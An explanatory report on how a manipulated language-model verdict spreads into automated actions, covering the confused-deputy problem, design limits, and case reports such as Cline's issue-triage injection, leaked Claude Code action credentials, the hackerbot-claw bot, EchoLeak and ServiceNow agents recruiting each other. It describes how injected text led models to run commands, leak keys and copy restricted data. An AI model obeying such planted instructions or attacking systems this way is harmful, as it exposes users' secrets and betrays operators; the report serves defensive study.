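# How a Manipulated Model Judgment Spreads into Automated Actions

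## How a model's verdict becomes an action

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Organisations use these models to make judgments, such as how to sort mail, how to score job applications, whether a bug report deserves attention, or whether to approve a claim. When a person reads the model's answer and then decides what to do, a bad answer may waste only that person's time. In many systems, though, other software acts on the answer directly by sending a message, changing a record, paying money or running code. The answer that the software relies on is the model's *verdict*, and what the software does because of it is the *downstream action*.

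The material that a model judges often comes from outsiders. An outsider who can change the verdict by changing that material also gains some influence over the action, without logging in to the system that carries it out. In *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, OWASP, an open community that ranks software risks, defines "excessive agency" as the weakness that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model go wrong. The risk rose from sixth in that edition of OWASP's list to third in the next, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. When OWASP (2026) announced the new edition in September, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, advised developers to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be tricked, and to put enforceable controls around what it can reach and do.

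### Five steps at a refund desk

A hypothetical refund desk at an online shop receives 1,000 requests a day. A model reads each request and marks it valid or invalid. The shop's software immediately pays claims marked valid if they are for $200 or less, and sends larger ones to a clerk. The software takes the amount and the customer's account from the order record, so the model supplies only the verdict. In an office without the model, a person would have something to do at each of the five steps between the customer's complaint and the payment.

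1. Outside material arrives. A customer fills in a form and says that a kettle came cracked. In a paper office somebody opened the envelope, saw who had sent it, and perhaps remembered six similar letters from the same address.
2. A model reads it. The shop's program joins its own instructions and the customer's text into a single input. A clerk also had both the refund policy and the letter on the desk, but rarely mixed up which was which.
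3. The model issues a verdict. The clerk judged too, and could put a doubtful letter aside, ring the customer or ask a colleague.
4. Software turns the verdict into an action. On "valid" it creates a payment order. The clerk used to fill in a slip, which meant looking at the claim again with the sum in plain view.
5. The action runs under some identity. The payment goes out through an account, token or key that the payment company accepts. This is the *acting identity*, and it fixes what the action can reach. A cashier once did this under their own name, up to their own limit, and had to answer for it.

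People at such desks made mistakes, and customers forged receipts then too, but several people, or one person on several occasions, had a chance to notice that something was wrong. At the automated desk, only step 3 assesses whether the kettle was really cracked, and steps 4 and 5 carry out whatever decision they receive.

The desk is hypothetical, but its speed is plausible. The insurer Lemonade automates over half of its claims and pays more than half instantly, according to Quartr's *Lemonade (LMND) Investor presentation summary*. Lemonade presented these figures to investors, and they cover automation in general, much of which may not involve a language model.

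*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides each step taken by an agent, a model that acts through software tools, into reasoning, constructing an action, and executing it. The paper argues that an attacker has to corrupt one of these stages. A malicious add-on that secretly copies a user's keys corrupts the execution, while a manipulated verdict corrupts the reasoning, after which the later stages can work exactly as their builders intended. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier surveys of the field often treated the model as the attacker's final target. In a web application, the model is more often an intermediary through which a weakness in one place reaches another.

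### Two ways to corrupt a verdict

*Prompt injection* is text in the material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. It is *indirect* when an attacker without direct access to the model puts the text in a document, message or web page. David C gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model follows it as though the recruiter had written it.

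This can work because of step 2. The model receives instructions and evidence in a single run of text, from which it predicts what comes next. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking the input as data, which the database engine then never interprets as a command. Developers can make prompt injection harder by training a model to favour its instructions over anything in the documents, or by labelling the documents as data, but these measures don't create the strict boundary between commands and data that a database has.

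*Judgment manipulation* changes a verdict through content that misleads the model without giving it any instruction. Qu and colleagues describe a model that reviews scientific papers. An author inserts a sentence claiming that leading experts admire the work, and the review comes out more favourable. The model has to read the paper to judge it, and the praise sways its judgment without being mistaken for a command. A sound verdict would not change when someone adds material irrelevant to the right answer.

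A system that ignores every injected command could still be swayed by a paper's boastful claims. The two problems need different defences, because a filter that looks for orders addressed to the model won't catch boasting.

The line between indirect prompt injection and judgment manipulation is less clear than the definitions suggest. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) planted a document containing a fabricated approval with a confidence score, and classed this as indirect prompt injection. But a false report that somebody has already approved a request gives no order, so it could also count as judgment manipulation. The line between judgment manipulation and ordinary fraud is also blurry. A customer who lies about the kettle has changed the evidence, and the lie might have worked on a clerk. Qu and colleagues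 exclude such cases because their definition covers only additions that would not sway a correct reasoner.

### The confused deputy

Computer security has had a name for this kind of problem since 1988, when Hardy told a "nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run) kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were stored in the same place. Users could also choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

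Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written, and became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler the extra permission. In Hardy's account, the underlying fault was that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the permission attached to the program, and had no way to specify which one a particular write should use. A *confused deputy* is a component with authority that is misled into using it by someone without that authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. With capabilities, the user could not have made the compiler write to the billing file, because the user would have had to supply a token for that file and did not have one.

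The claimant at the refund desk cannot issue a payment, but the claimant's text shapes the model's verdict, which releases a payment under the desk's identity. This closely parallels the classical confused deputy. David C draws the same parallel but adds that developers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas language models are "inherently confusable", so developers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. That seems right for prompt injection. Judgment manipulation adds a difficulty that Hardy's tokens do not address, because the desk has authority to pay claimants. When a misled model approves a bogus $150 claim, the software draws on the right account for the right kind of payment, but the reason for paying is false.

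David C also cites a rule of thumb from a public exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is easy to apply to an assistant that reads email from strangers, since no stranger should be able to use its more powerful tools. It is harder to apply to the refund desk, because no claimant has the right to issue a payment, and the rule, taken literally, would rule out automatic refunds. A shop that wants them has to decide how much a stranger's text may trigger.

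A manipulated judgment can also pass through several components before it becomes an action. The system that Safin and colleagues built has a supervisor that routes tasks, a researcher that fetches documents, a validator that reviews, and an executor that can change a database. The researcher and the validator are language models. When the researcher summarises a hostile document, the validator sees the summary but not where it came from. If the executor trusts the validator's output without checking it, it will act on an outsider's claim, even though the researcher that read the hostile document had little power of its own.

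### Three designs

How much a corrupted verdict can do depends heavily on how much of the action the model gets to write.

In the narrowest design, the model picks from fixed outcomes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares one version to a "switch" statement, which jumps to one of several prewritten branches of code. The paper's example is a customer-service bot that can only fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the right settings page. In another example, an assistant gathers a month's invoices, and a separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it contains an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have achieved the same result by supplying a real one.

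The refund desk uses this design, with two words on its list, so no wording in a complaint can make it send an email or delete an order. But a wrong answer about an invoice still puts a stray file into a message to the accounts department, and a wrong "valid" still pays out up to $200. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the switch design as immune to prompt injection when the results of the actions never come back to the model. That immunity does not extend to the refund model, which has to read the claimant's text to judge it.

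A looser design lets the model fill in the details of an action whose type the software has already fixed. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. Before opening the calendar, the assistant commits to reading today's entries and then writing to the boss's address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hostile calendar entry cannot add a third step or redirect the email, but it can change the body of the message in any way. The refund desk would fall into this category if the model also wrote the amount or the account number, because the complaint could then influence those fields.

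At the far end, the model has open-ended tools, such as a command line, a browser or a full mail account, and decides how to use them. OWASP gives the example of an application that only needs to write output to a file. If its developer gives the model a general command line, the model can also run other commands, whereas a purpose-built function could only write files. A refund agent of this type would be given a login to the payments console and asked to sort out the day's complaints. It would make a series of small decisions rather than issue a single verdict, and the complaints might influence each one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought general-purpose agents built on the current class of models were unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees.

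In the two looser designs, the model's free text passes to other software. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man says that trusting this output without checking it is like giving users indirect access to functions they should not control. It rates drafting text for a person to review as a safer use, and rates anything that automatically runs code, changes systems, queries databases or sends messages outside the organisation as higher-risk.

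### Limits and measures

The *blast radius* of a verdict is everything it could change, leak or spend before someone stopped it, if it were wrong in the worst way. For a system with tools, David C describes the worst case as the harm an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. At the refund desk, the blast radius is up to $200 for each bogus claim that gets through before anyone notices. This limit holds only if the desk's payment key can do nothing except pay refunds.

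Whether the key can do more depends on whether the system follows *least privilege*, the principle of giving each component only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended it as early as 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, because it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". OWASP describes two common lapses: a tool meant only to read a database connects under an account that can also change and delete entries, and a tool meant to fetch one user's documents logs in with an account that can open everyone's.

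An *authorization check* is a rule, enforced outside the model, that decides whether an action may run, regardless of what the model concluded. Saltzer and Schroeder said a system should check every access to every object for authority. OWASP recommends that the systems receiving a model's requests do the checking, so that the model does not decide its own permissions. The $200 ceiling is an authorization check, and so is a rule that the order must exist and must not already have been refunded, but neither can establish whether the kettle was cracked.

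A *human checkpoint* is a point at which a person must approve an action before it runs, such as the clerk's review of claims above $200. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

Testing such safeguards takes more than one measure, because the system can block a forbidden action even when the model wrongly approves it. Safin and colleagues introduced the *judgment bypass rate*, the share of attacked unsafe cases in which an attack skipped or defeated the model's review. They also report the *unsafe action rate*, the share of unsafe cases in which the system carried out the forbidden action. Suppose the shop tests its desk with 20 manipulated bogus claims. The model marks 10 of them valid, and a check on the order record stops 8 of those. The judgment bypass rate is 50% and the unsafe action rate is 10%, so the second figure alone would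 not show the shop that its model failed half the time. Refusing every claim would bring both rates to zero, so testers also measure *over-blocking*, the refusal of legitimate actions by a safeguard. They use the false positive rate, which is 5% if the desk turns away 5 of 100 honest customers.

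## Case reports from software projects that let a model triage public submissions

Many open-source software projects keep their code on GitHub, a site where anyone with a free account can open an *issue* (a public bug report or request) or propose a change to the code (a *pull request*). Someone has to *triage* the issues, which means reading them, labeling them and passing them to the right people. Many maintainers now leave this to a language model.

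The model usually runs inside GitHub Actions, a service that starts an automated job when a chosen event occurs, such as someone opening an issue. Projects often build and publish their software through the same service, so a job that reads strangers' text can run alongside jobs that have the credentials to publish a release. In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorized version of a popular program whose triage job had been open to manipulation for seven weeks.

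### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source programming assistant with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a job in which Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, read and responded to each new issue. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, reports that anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue, and that the job copied the issue's title directly into the model's instructions. The model could run commands, edit files and browse the web, most of which is unnecessary for sorting bug reports.

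The job's permissions looked harmless because its GitHub token could read the code and write to issues, but could not change the code or publish anything. The only other secret the job could reach directly was the key used to bill the project for the model. Khan tested the weakness on a copy of the repository, and the model ran the planted command in every attempt. By itself, the weakness would have given an attacker a temporary machine and the use of Claude at someone else's expense.

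The release keys belonged to a different job, which published a test version of Cline every night. But both jobs had access to the repository's cache, a store of files that GitHub provides so that jobs don't have to download the same components each time. Any job running on the repository's main branch can read and write to this cache, even if it doesn't need to. The nightly job loaded components from the cache before publishing. An intruder who could run commands in the triage job could therefore put altered components in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and so run code in the job that held the release keys.

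Those keys were meant for publishing test versions, but they could also publish production versions. The two marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension issue tokens per publisher, not per extension, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under the same publisher. On npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline released both nightly and production versions of its command-line program in the same package. A reviewer would naturally have checked the triage token's permissions first, but judging the risk from those permissions alone would have badly underestimated the damage an attacker could do through the job.

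Khan reported all this on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Further messages on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February got no substantive reply. On 9 February Khan published the findings, and Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan they held working Cline credentials for npm and one of the marketplaces. Khan told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every publication token and that an audit of its releases up to 9 February had found nothing unauthorized.

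According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They checked their work on npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed zero active tokens because the exposed one did not appear in that view.

OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. The only change from the previous version was an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent unrelated to Cline. The editor extensions were unaffected. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., marked 2.3.0 as withdrawn at 11:30, and revoked the right token.

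Cline had told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases, which reduced its exposure. But that approval was a step in Cline's own release process, and anyone who held the token could bypass it by publishing directly to npm.

#### How bad it was

The figure of roughly 4,000 downloads comes from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), a report by the security company StepSecurity. Some later accounts treat these downloads as separate affected machines, including grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* and The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, which mentions roughly 4,000 developer systems. But one machine can download a package several times, and automated build systems do so constantly. The total is also about normal for a single night. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs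 OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports 418,545 downloads of the package over the preceding 30 days, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours.

Specialists disagreed about how serious the payload was. Likhith treated OpenClaw as dangerous to plant on a developer's machine because it can run commands, read the whole disk and stay active in the background after a restart. Plate pointed out that the rogue version neither installed nor started that background service, and thought the episode had "more the character of a prank than a serious attack". OSV lists the severity as low. Plate seems to be right about the harm that occurred. But the intruder could have used the same token to send a far worse payload to the same machines, and nothing in Cline's defences determined which payload the intruder chose.

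StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but the package stayed up for nearly eight more hours. Someone had published it by hand from a user account, and it lacked the cryptographic record that ties a package to the build that produced it. npm could have rejected such a package. Cline had already set up *trusted publishing*, in which an approved build job obtains a short-lived credential for each release, but as far as Plate could tell from the registry's data, Cline had never disabled the older route using long-lived tokens.

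#### How the intruder got in

Much of the press treats the first step as settled. The Hacker News (2026) described Khan's attack chain, from the injected issue title to the stolen credentials, and added that "this is exactly what happened". Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. That can't be literally right, because Cline had removed the triage job on 9 February. The release on 17 February required only a token that somebody had taken earlier.

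Khan was more careful, and called it unclear whether the intruder had come in through the triage job, but thought it "the most obvious path". Cline's nightly job had failed several times between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggested cache tampering, possibly with a tool Khan had written and released.

The best evidence for that path comes from Michael Bargury's search of a public archive of GitHub activity, reported in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). On 28 January, an account that did not belong to Khan copied Cline's repository and, twelve minutes later, opened an issue whose title contained an injected instruction. The wording followed Khan's tests, which anyone could have read because Khan had run them in a public copy of the repository. The day before, the account had attacked a test repository of the software company New Relic by a method that involved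 no model. Bargury thought its owner was a bug-bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward. An earlier post on the same investigation, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, called the issue the "confirmed" point of entry.

The AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* entry uses the phrase "reportedly exploited", which is about right, because the evidence is too weak for "confirmed". The script that the injected instruction led to was gone by the time Bargury looked for it, so its contents are unknown. Neither Bargury nor Khan produced a log of the model obeying that issue, or anything that ties the account to the person who published on 17 February. Cline's post-mortem explains what an attacker could do through the triage job and then covers a third party's use of the still-active token, but it does not describe the theft itself.

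The route existed and worked in a copy of the repository. A stranger tried it on the real repository, the nightly job began to misbehave three days later, and someone eventually used an exposed token. It would be surprising if these events were unconnected. The case is strong evidence that a misled triage model can open the way to a release, and good but circumstantial evidence that this happened here.

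#### Which controls would have stopped it

Khan recommended removing the triage model's access to the command line and file editing, keeping the cache out of any job that holds release keys, and publishing nightly versions under a separate name with separate credentials. The attack depended on all three weaknesses, so any one of these changes would have stopped it, and none of them relies on the model detecting a trick. Cline removed the cache from its release jobs and, according to OSV, moved npm publishing to short-lived credentials. Such a credential would no longer have worked eight days after the clean-up. grith lists further changes from the post-mortem, including a requirement to verify that replaced credentials no longer work and a formal process for handling reports like Khan's.

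### The same arrangement in other projects

Other projects had configurations like Cline's. In December 2025 the security company Aikido had publicly described jobs that paste a stranger's text into a model's instructions and give the model tools that run with a powerful token. In Aikido's report, *PromptPwnd*, Daelman found such jobs built on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and on GitHub's own AI service, and wrote that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected. Daelman added that only some of the workflows had a confirmed path to exploitation. Anyone could start some of them by filing an issue, while others were limited to a project's collaborators.

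Aikido's most detailed example is the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, where a Gemini model triaged issues from the public. The triage job held a key for the model, an access token for Google's cloud and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. Aikido reproduced the job in a private copy with test credentials and filed an issue containing hidden instructions. The model wrote the credentials into the issue's text, where any visitor could have read them if the repository had been public.

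Unlike Cline's model, this one was limited to a short list of commands for viewing, commenting on and editing issues, and printing text. The list failed as a safeguard because the model could access the secrets and publish them by editing a public issue. Google fixed the problem within four days of Aikido's report.

Aikido ran that test itself. Microsoft (2026) has since reported attempts by unknown outsiders in public repositories, aimed at AI-assisted jobs from several vendors. One attempt targeted a bot that resolved issues for a copy of a large documentation project and could search files, read them and open pull requests. Someone submitted what looked like a feature request, and the bot prepared a pull request that added hostile code to a documentation page. The code would have stolen visitors' login sessions if a maintainer or another automated process had merged the change. The bot's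 identity allowed it to propose changes but not accept them, and that limit still held after the model was manipulated. Microsoft thinks the actor was using the copy to rehearse.

### The flaw in Anthropic's own action

Cline's triage job used the Claude Code action, a ready-made component from Anthropic that lets projects run Claude inside GitHub's automated jobs. A flaw in such a component affects every project that uses it. On 1 June, *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) described a flaw in the action. RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, had reported it on 12 January, and Anthropic had fixed it by 16 January.

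By default, the action can read and change a project's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. Anthropic therefore added an authorization check so that only people with permission to change the repository could start a job. However, the check let through all GitHub Apps, which are automated accounts that project administrators install to help run a repository.

Anyone can register a GitHub App, and an app can open an issue in any public repository, even if no administrator has installed it there. A stranger's app could therefore show the model text as though a trusted colleague had written it. Only one of the action's two modes also checked that the account belonged to a human.

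Anthropic used the action to triage issues in its own repositories. RyotaK showed that an issue written to look like a technical fault could lead the model to reveal credentials from the job's environment, and that an attacker could exchange those credentials for a token with write access to the repository. With write access to the action's source repository, an attacker could have altered the action for every project that depended on it. The Hacker News found no public sign that anyone had used this attack on a live target, and noted that RyotaK had demonstrated it only in test repositories. The authorization check, which was ordinary code, failed because it accepted the wrong class of accounts. Anthropic fixed it by refusing apps by default.

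RyotaK also found that Anthropic's published example of a triage job allowed any user to start it, so an attacker needed no trick with apps. Many projects had copied the example. Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky, but recommended it for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. RyotaK objected that permission to label issues also allows editing them. An attacker who stole a triage job's token could wait for a trusted maintainer to ask Claude for help in an issue, then alter the issue's text before the model read it. A second, more powerful job would accept the altered text because a trusted person had opened the issue.

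This follows the same basic route as the Cline attack. A job with few permissions and a job with more permissions share a store, and the more privileged job doesn't check who last wrote to it. The store was a cache of software components at Cline and the issue tracker here. Anthropic responded by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the job began.

Anthropic scored the problems at 7.8 on the industry's ten-point severity scale and paid RyotaK $4,800. Microsoft reported another flaw on 29 April. Anthropic had isolated the action's command-line tool from the job's secrets, but the tool for reading files ran outside that isolation. In a laboratory test, Microsoft's researchers used an injected instruction to obtain the key for Anthropic's service, bypassing both the model's tendency to withhold credentials and GitHub's automatic scan for leaked ones. Anthropic fixed the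 flaw on 5 May. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* describes a later flaw in which the action checked a user's permission against one event but filtered late comments against another, so text added after the permission check could get through.

RyotaK has reported around 50 ways of getting past Claude Code's permission system and advises against opening these jobs to the public at all. That advice may be too pessimistic for a job that can only pick one label from a list, but it is fair for jobs with a command line or access to secrets, given that researchers kept finding errors in the code that checks authorization.

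### hackerbot-claw

In late February 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw began attacking automated jobs in well-known open-source projects. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on a Claude model, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026). Pillar Security judged from the timing of the account's actions that software chose each move while a human set the strategy. Robinson's *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (2026), an advisory sent to open-source maintainers on 1 March, rated the campaign high severity.

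Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, reported that the campaign used five techniques and stole a token with write permission from one of GitHub's most popular repositories. According to a summary on daily.dev, the attacker succeeded against five of seven targets. The worst hit was Trivy, a security scanner, where the attacker deleted 178 releases. But most of these successes were an older kind of attack that did not require a model to misjudge anything. The bot exploited jobs that ran a stranger's code or treated the name of a file or branch as a command.

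Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, faced both kinds of attack on the same morning. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, gives a full account. Early on 27 February, the bot sent two pull requests to one of Datadog's repositories, where a conventional job mishandled file names. The second attempt worked. The bot ran a command under the job's identity, which had write access to the repository, and pushed a harmless change to a new branch. It got no further because Datadog's organisation-wide rules stop any automated job from changing the main branch, altering release tags or approving pull requests.

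Less than two hours later, the bot opened two issues in the repository of Datadog's main product, where a Claude model reads incoming issues and assigns each one to a team. One issue contained injected instructions to label every open issue, and the other contained instructions to alter the file that records who is responsible for which code. The model identified both as attempts to manipulate it and continued the triage. Hamsen and colleagues say that even a successful injection could not have reached sensitive secrets, opened a pull request or changed any code, though the attack never tested those limits.

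The bot tried something similar on another project, which used Claude to review pull requests. According to Pillar Security, it replaced the project's file of standing instructions for Claude with a hostile version. The Hacker News reports that Claude noticed and refused to follow the new instructions.

A Claude model obeyed every time in Khan's tests, but the attacks there were too different for these refusals to show that the defence had improved. The bot's messages to Datadog openly ordered the model to disregard its instructions, whereas Khan's text passed for a routine step in the task. Hamsen and colleagues discourage confidence in the model, citing Anthropic's own estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.6, then a recent model, and a 40.7% chance against the somewhat older Sonnet 4.5. A model with either record would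 usually refuse the first two attempts.

Datadog also used a model for defense. Its in-house system classifies each pull request as benign or malicious, and it raised an alert within seconds of the bot's first pull request. This model also classifies hostile text, so an attacker could try to manipulate it, but a malicious verdict only triggers a message to a security team. An attacker who fooled it would have avoided an alert but gained no new permissions.

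### What case reports can and cannot show

A single case can settle whether something is possible. Anyone who reviewed Cline's triage job by looking at its token would reasonably have called it low-risk. Khan's demonstration shows that this way of reviewing a job is unsound, and it would show that even if nobody had ever attacked Cline. Cases are also useful for showing how failures happen. A survey or a laboratory benchmark would probably have missed the shared cache, the test credentials that worked in production and the app that was mistaken for a colleague, and each of these details suggests a specific repair.

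These case reports don't show how often break-ins happen. Hamsen and colleagues counted more than 10,000 public workflows that use Anthropic's action, but dividing the handful of known break-ins by that number would give a small but meaningless rate. Many of those workflows start only for trusted users, so they don't belong in the denominator. The numerator also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed or reported. For example, Cline's audit in February found no unauthorized releases, although an outsider held a working token at the time.

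The cases that become public are not a fair sample either. Researchers pick targets they expect to break and write up the ones that do, and companies are more willing to describe attacks they contained. Aikido, StepSecurity, Snyk and Datadog sell security products, and grith was about to launch one. Their facts mostly agree, but they have a reason to present each incident as the start of a trend. Repeated coverage also makes the incidents seem more numerous than they are. The AI Incident Database lists five reports under the single Cline incident, and many articles about it rely on Khan's original post.

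Nearly every case here also involves an injected instruction that led, or could have led, to something conspicuous, such as a leaked key or a strange release. Judgment manipulation would leave far fewer traces. If a well-phrased comment caused a triage model to label a serious security report a duplicate, maintainers would see one more closed issue, and anyone who reopened it later would probably assume the closure was an ordinary mistake. The scarcity of such cases in the public record is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

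## Case reports from content review, mail, service desks and payments

In the GitHub incidents, attackers mostly used a misled model to reach something else, such as a key or a release. A fraudster trying to advertise on a platform where a model screens ads wants only the approval itself.

### A scam page written for an automated reviewer

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March 2026, describes an advertising page with hidden text that told any model reviewing the advertisement to approve it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searches the company's web page data for hostile material and reported this page in December 2025. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and a button led visitors to a shop.

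The researchers counted 24 injection attempts in the page, hidden by a range of methods that its writer had labelled in the code. The repetition makes sense because the fraudster needs only one copy to get past a filter and reach the model. Part of the hidden text claimed that a compliance team had already cleared the advertisement. Like the fabricated approval in Safin and colleagues' experiment, this claim falls somewhere between an instruction and a lie about the evidence.

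Unit 42 describes a web page designed to get past an AI advertisement reviewer, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed advertisement checker. Its heading nevertheless calls this case the first real-world "bypass" of AI advertisement review. The report doesn't name a platform that screened the page or show any model's verdict on it. The page being online is little evidence that it passed review, because anyone can put up a web page without an advertising platform's approval. The evidence shows that somebody expected a model to be judging advertisements and tried to fool it, but it is unknown whether any such model read the page.

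The same report sorts the injected text that Unit 42 found across the web by what its writers wanted.

| Aim | Share |
|---|---|
| Make the model produce irrelevant output | 28.6% |
| Destroy data | 14.2% |
| Get past content moderation | 9.5% |
| Keep AI systems from using the page | 8.1% |
| Push a site up in search results or recommendations | 8.1% |
| Trigger an unauthorized transaction | 6.2% |

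The rest had various other aims. Unit 42 does not report the total number of pages, so 9.5% could be a handful or thousands.

The researchers graded each injection by the harm it would do if it worked, because they could rarely see whether it had. Data destruction therefore counts as "critical" in the report. One example is a single hidden line telling the model to delete its database, though a model that summarises web pages usually has no database to delete. Another "critical" page combines destructive commands with a demand to stop collecting its data, which looks more like a protest against scraping than a serious attempt at sabotage.

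In four of the twelve examples, the writer wanted an agent to take out a paid subscription, make a donation, buy a pair of running shoes for $45, or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Two others were written to sway a model's judgment. One, on a personal website, is an instruction for recruiters' software to rate the site's owner as extremely well qualified, and the other, on a spa's website, is a request for glowing reviews. Unit 42 does not report that any agent paid or that any recruiter's system gave the requested rating. Most of the pages were much cruder than the one selling glasses. About three quarters contained only one injected prompt, and visible text was the most common way of delivering one, at 37.8%.

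Unit 42 concludes that attackers are now "actively" using indirect prompt injection as a weapon. This fairly describes what people are putting on web pages, but the report contains no evidence of resulting losses.

An advertising platform could show its reviewer only what a visitor would see, which would remove hidden text but leave the visible lies about the glasses. It could also hold a new advertiser's campaign until it had verified the advertiser's identity, a check that nothing written on the page can change.

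### Attacks that begin with an ordinary message

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats for relevant material and giving what it finds to a language model. Since anyone can send an employee an email, a stranger's text can end up in the same input as confidential documents.

Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, turned this into an attack called EchoLeak, which Ravia (2025) details in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to open a link or do anything else unusual. The researchers sent an email that appeared to cover common workplace topics. When an employee later asked Copilot about one of those topics, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material. The email's instructions led the model to put the most sensitive information it had been given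 into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent that information to a server the researchers controlled.

Microsoft had several safeguards against this. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but it let the email through because its instructions seemed to be addressed to the human recipient. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched material from elsewhere on request. The researchers also got Copilot to leave the email out of its cited sources, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect it.

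Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to fetch something for it, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem again. The attack could leak anything in the model's input, including the conversation so far and any documents Copilot had retrieved. It did not give the attacker unrestricted access to the company's files, since what Copilot retrieved depended partly on what the employee asked.

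Copilot's model only wrote an answer, and the browser sent the data to outsiders while displaying it. The model had no tool for sending data to outsiders, so a review that listed its tools would have missed this route. A stricter rule about what the browser could load would have closed it, even if the model was completely misled.

EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) dates the discovery to January 2025, and Aim published the details in June, after Microsoft had dealt with the flaw. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. The subtitle of a later case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), calls it a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate only in that the researchers attacked a product in commercial use. The study's own timeline records that analysts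 found no exploitation in the wild.

Like an email, a payment can carry a hostile message. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent €0.02 to a customer's account with injected text in the description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could deliver a personalised phishing message inside the bank's app. This too was a demonstration, and it produced a deceptive message but moved no money beyond the two cents.

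#### One agent recruits another

ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to handle internal requests, such as reports of IT problems. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and pass on work that one agent cannot do alone. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, which sells security for business software, tested how this feature handles requests that contain hostile instructions.

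Costello set up a user who could create tickets but could not read anyone else's. This user filed a ticket with instructions in its description. An administrator then used an agent designed to read, summarise and categorise tickets. The instructions told this agent to copy the contents of a restricted ticket, and to look for help if it could not. ServiceNow's coordinating software found a second agent that could read, create and update records. The second agent copied the restricted text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it.

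ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In further tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and, where the system could send mail, to email record contents to an outside address.

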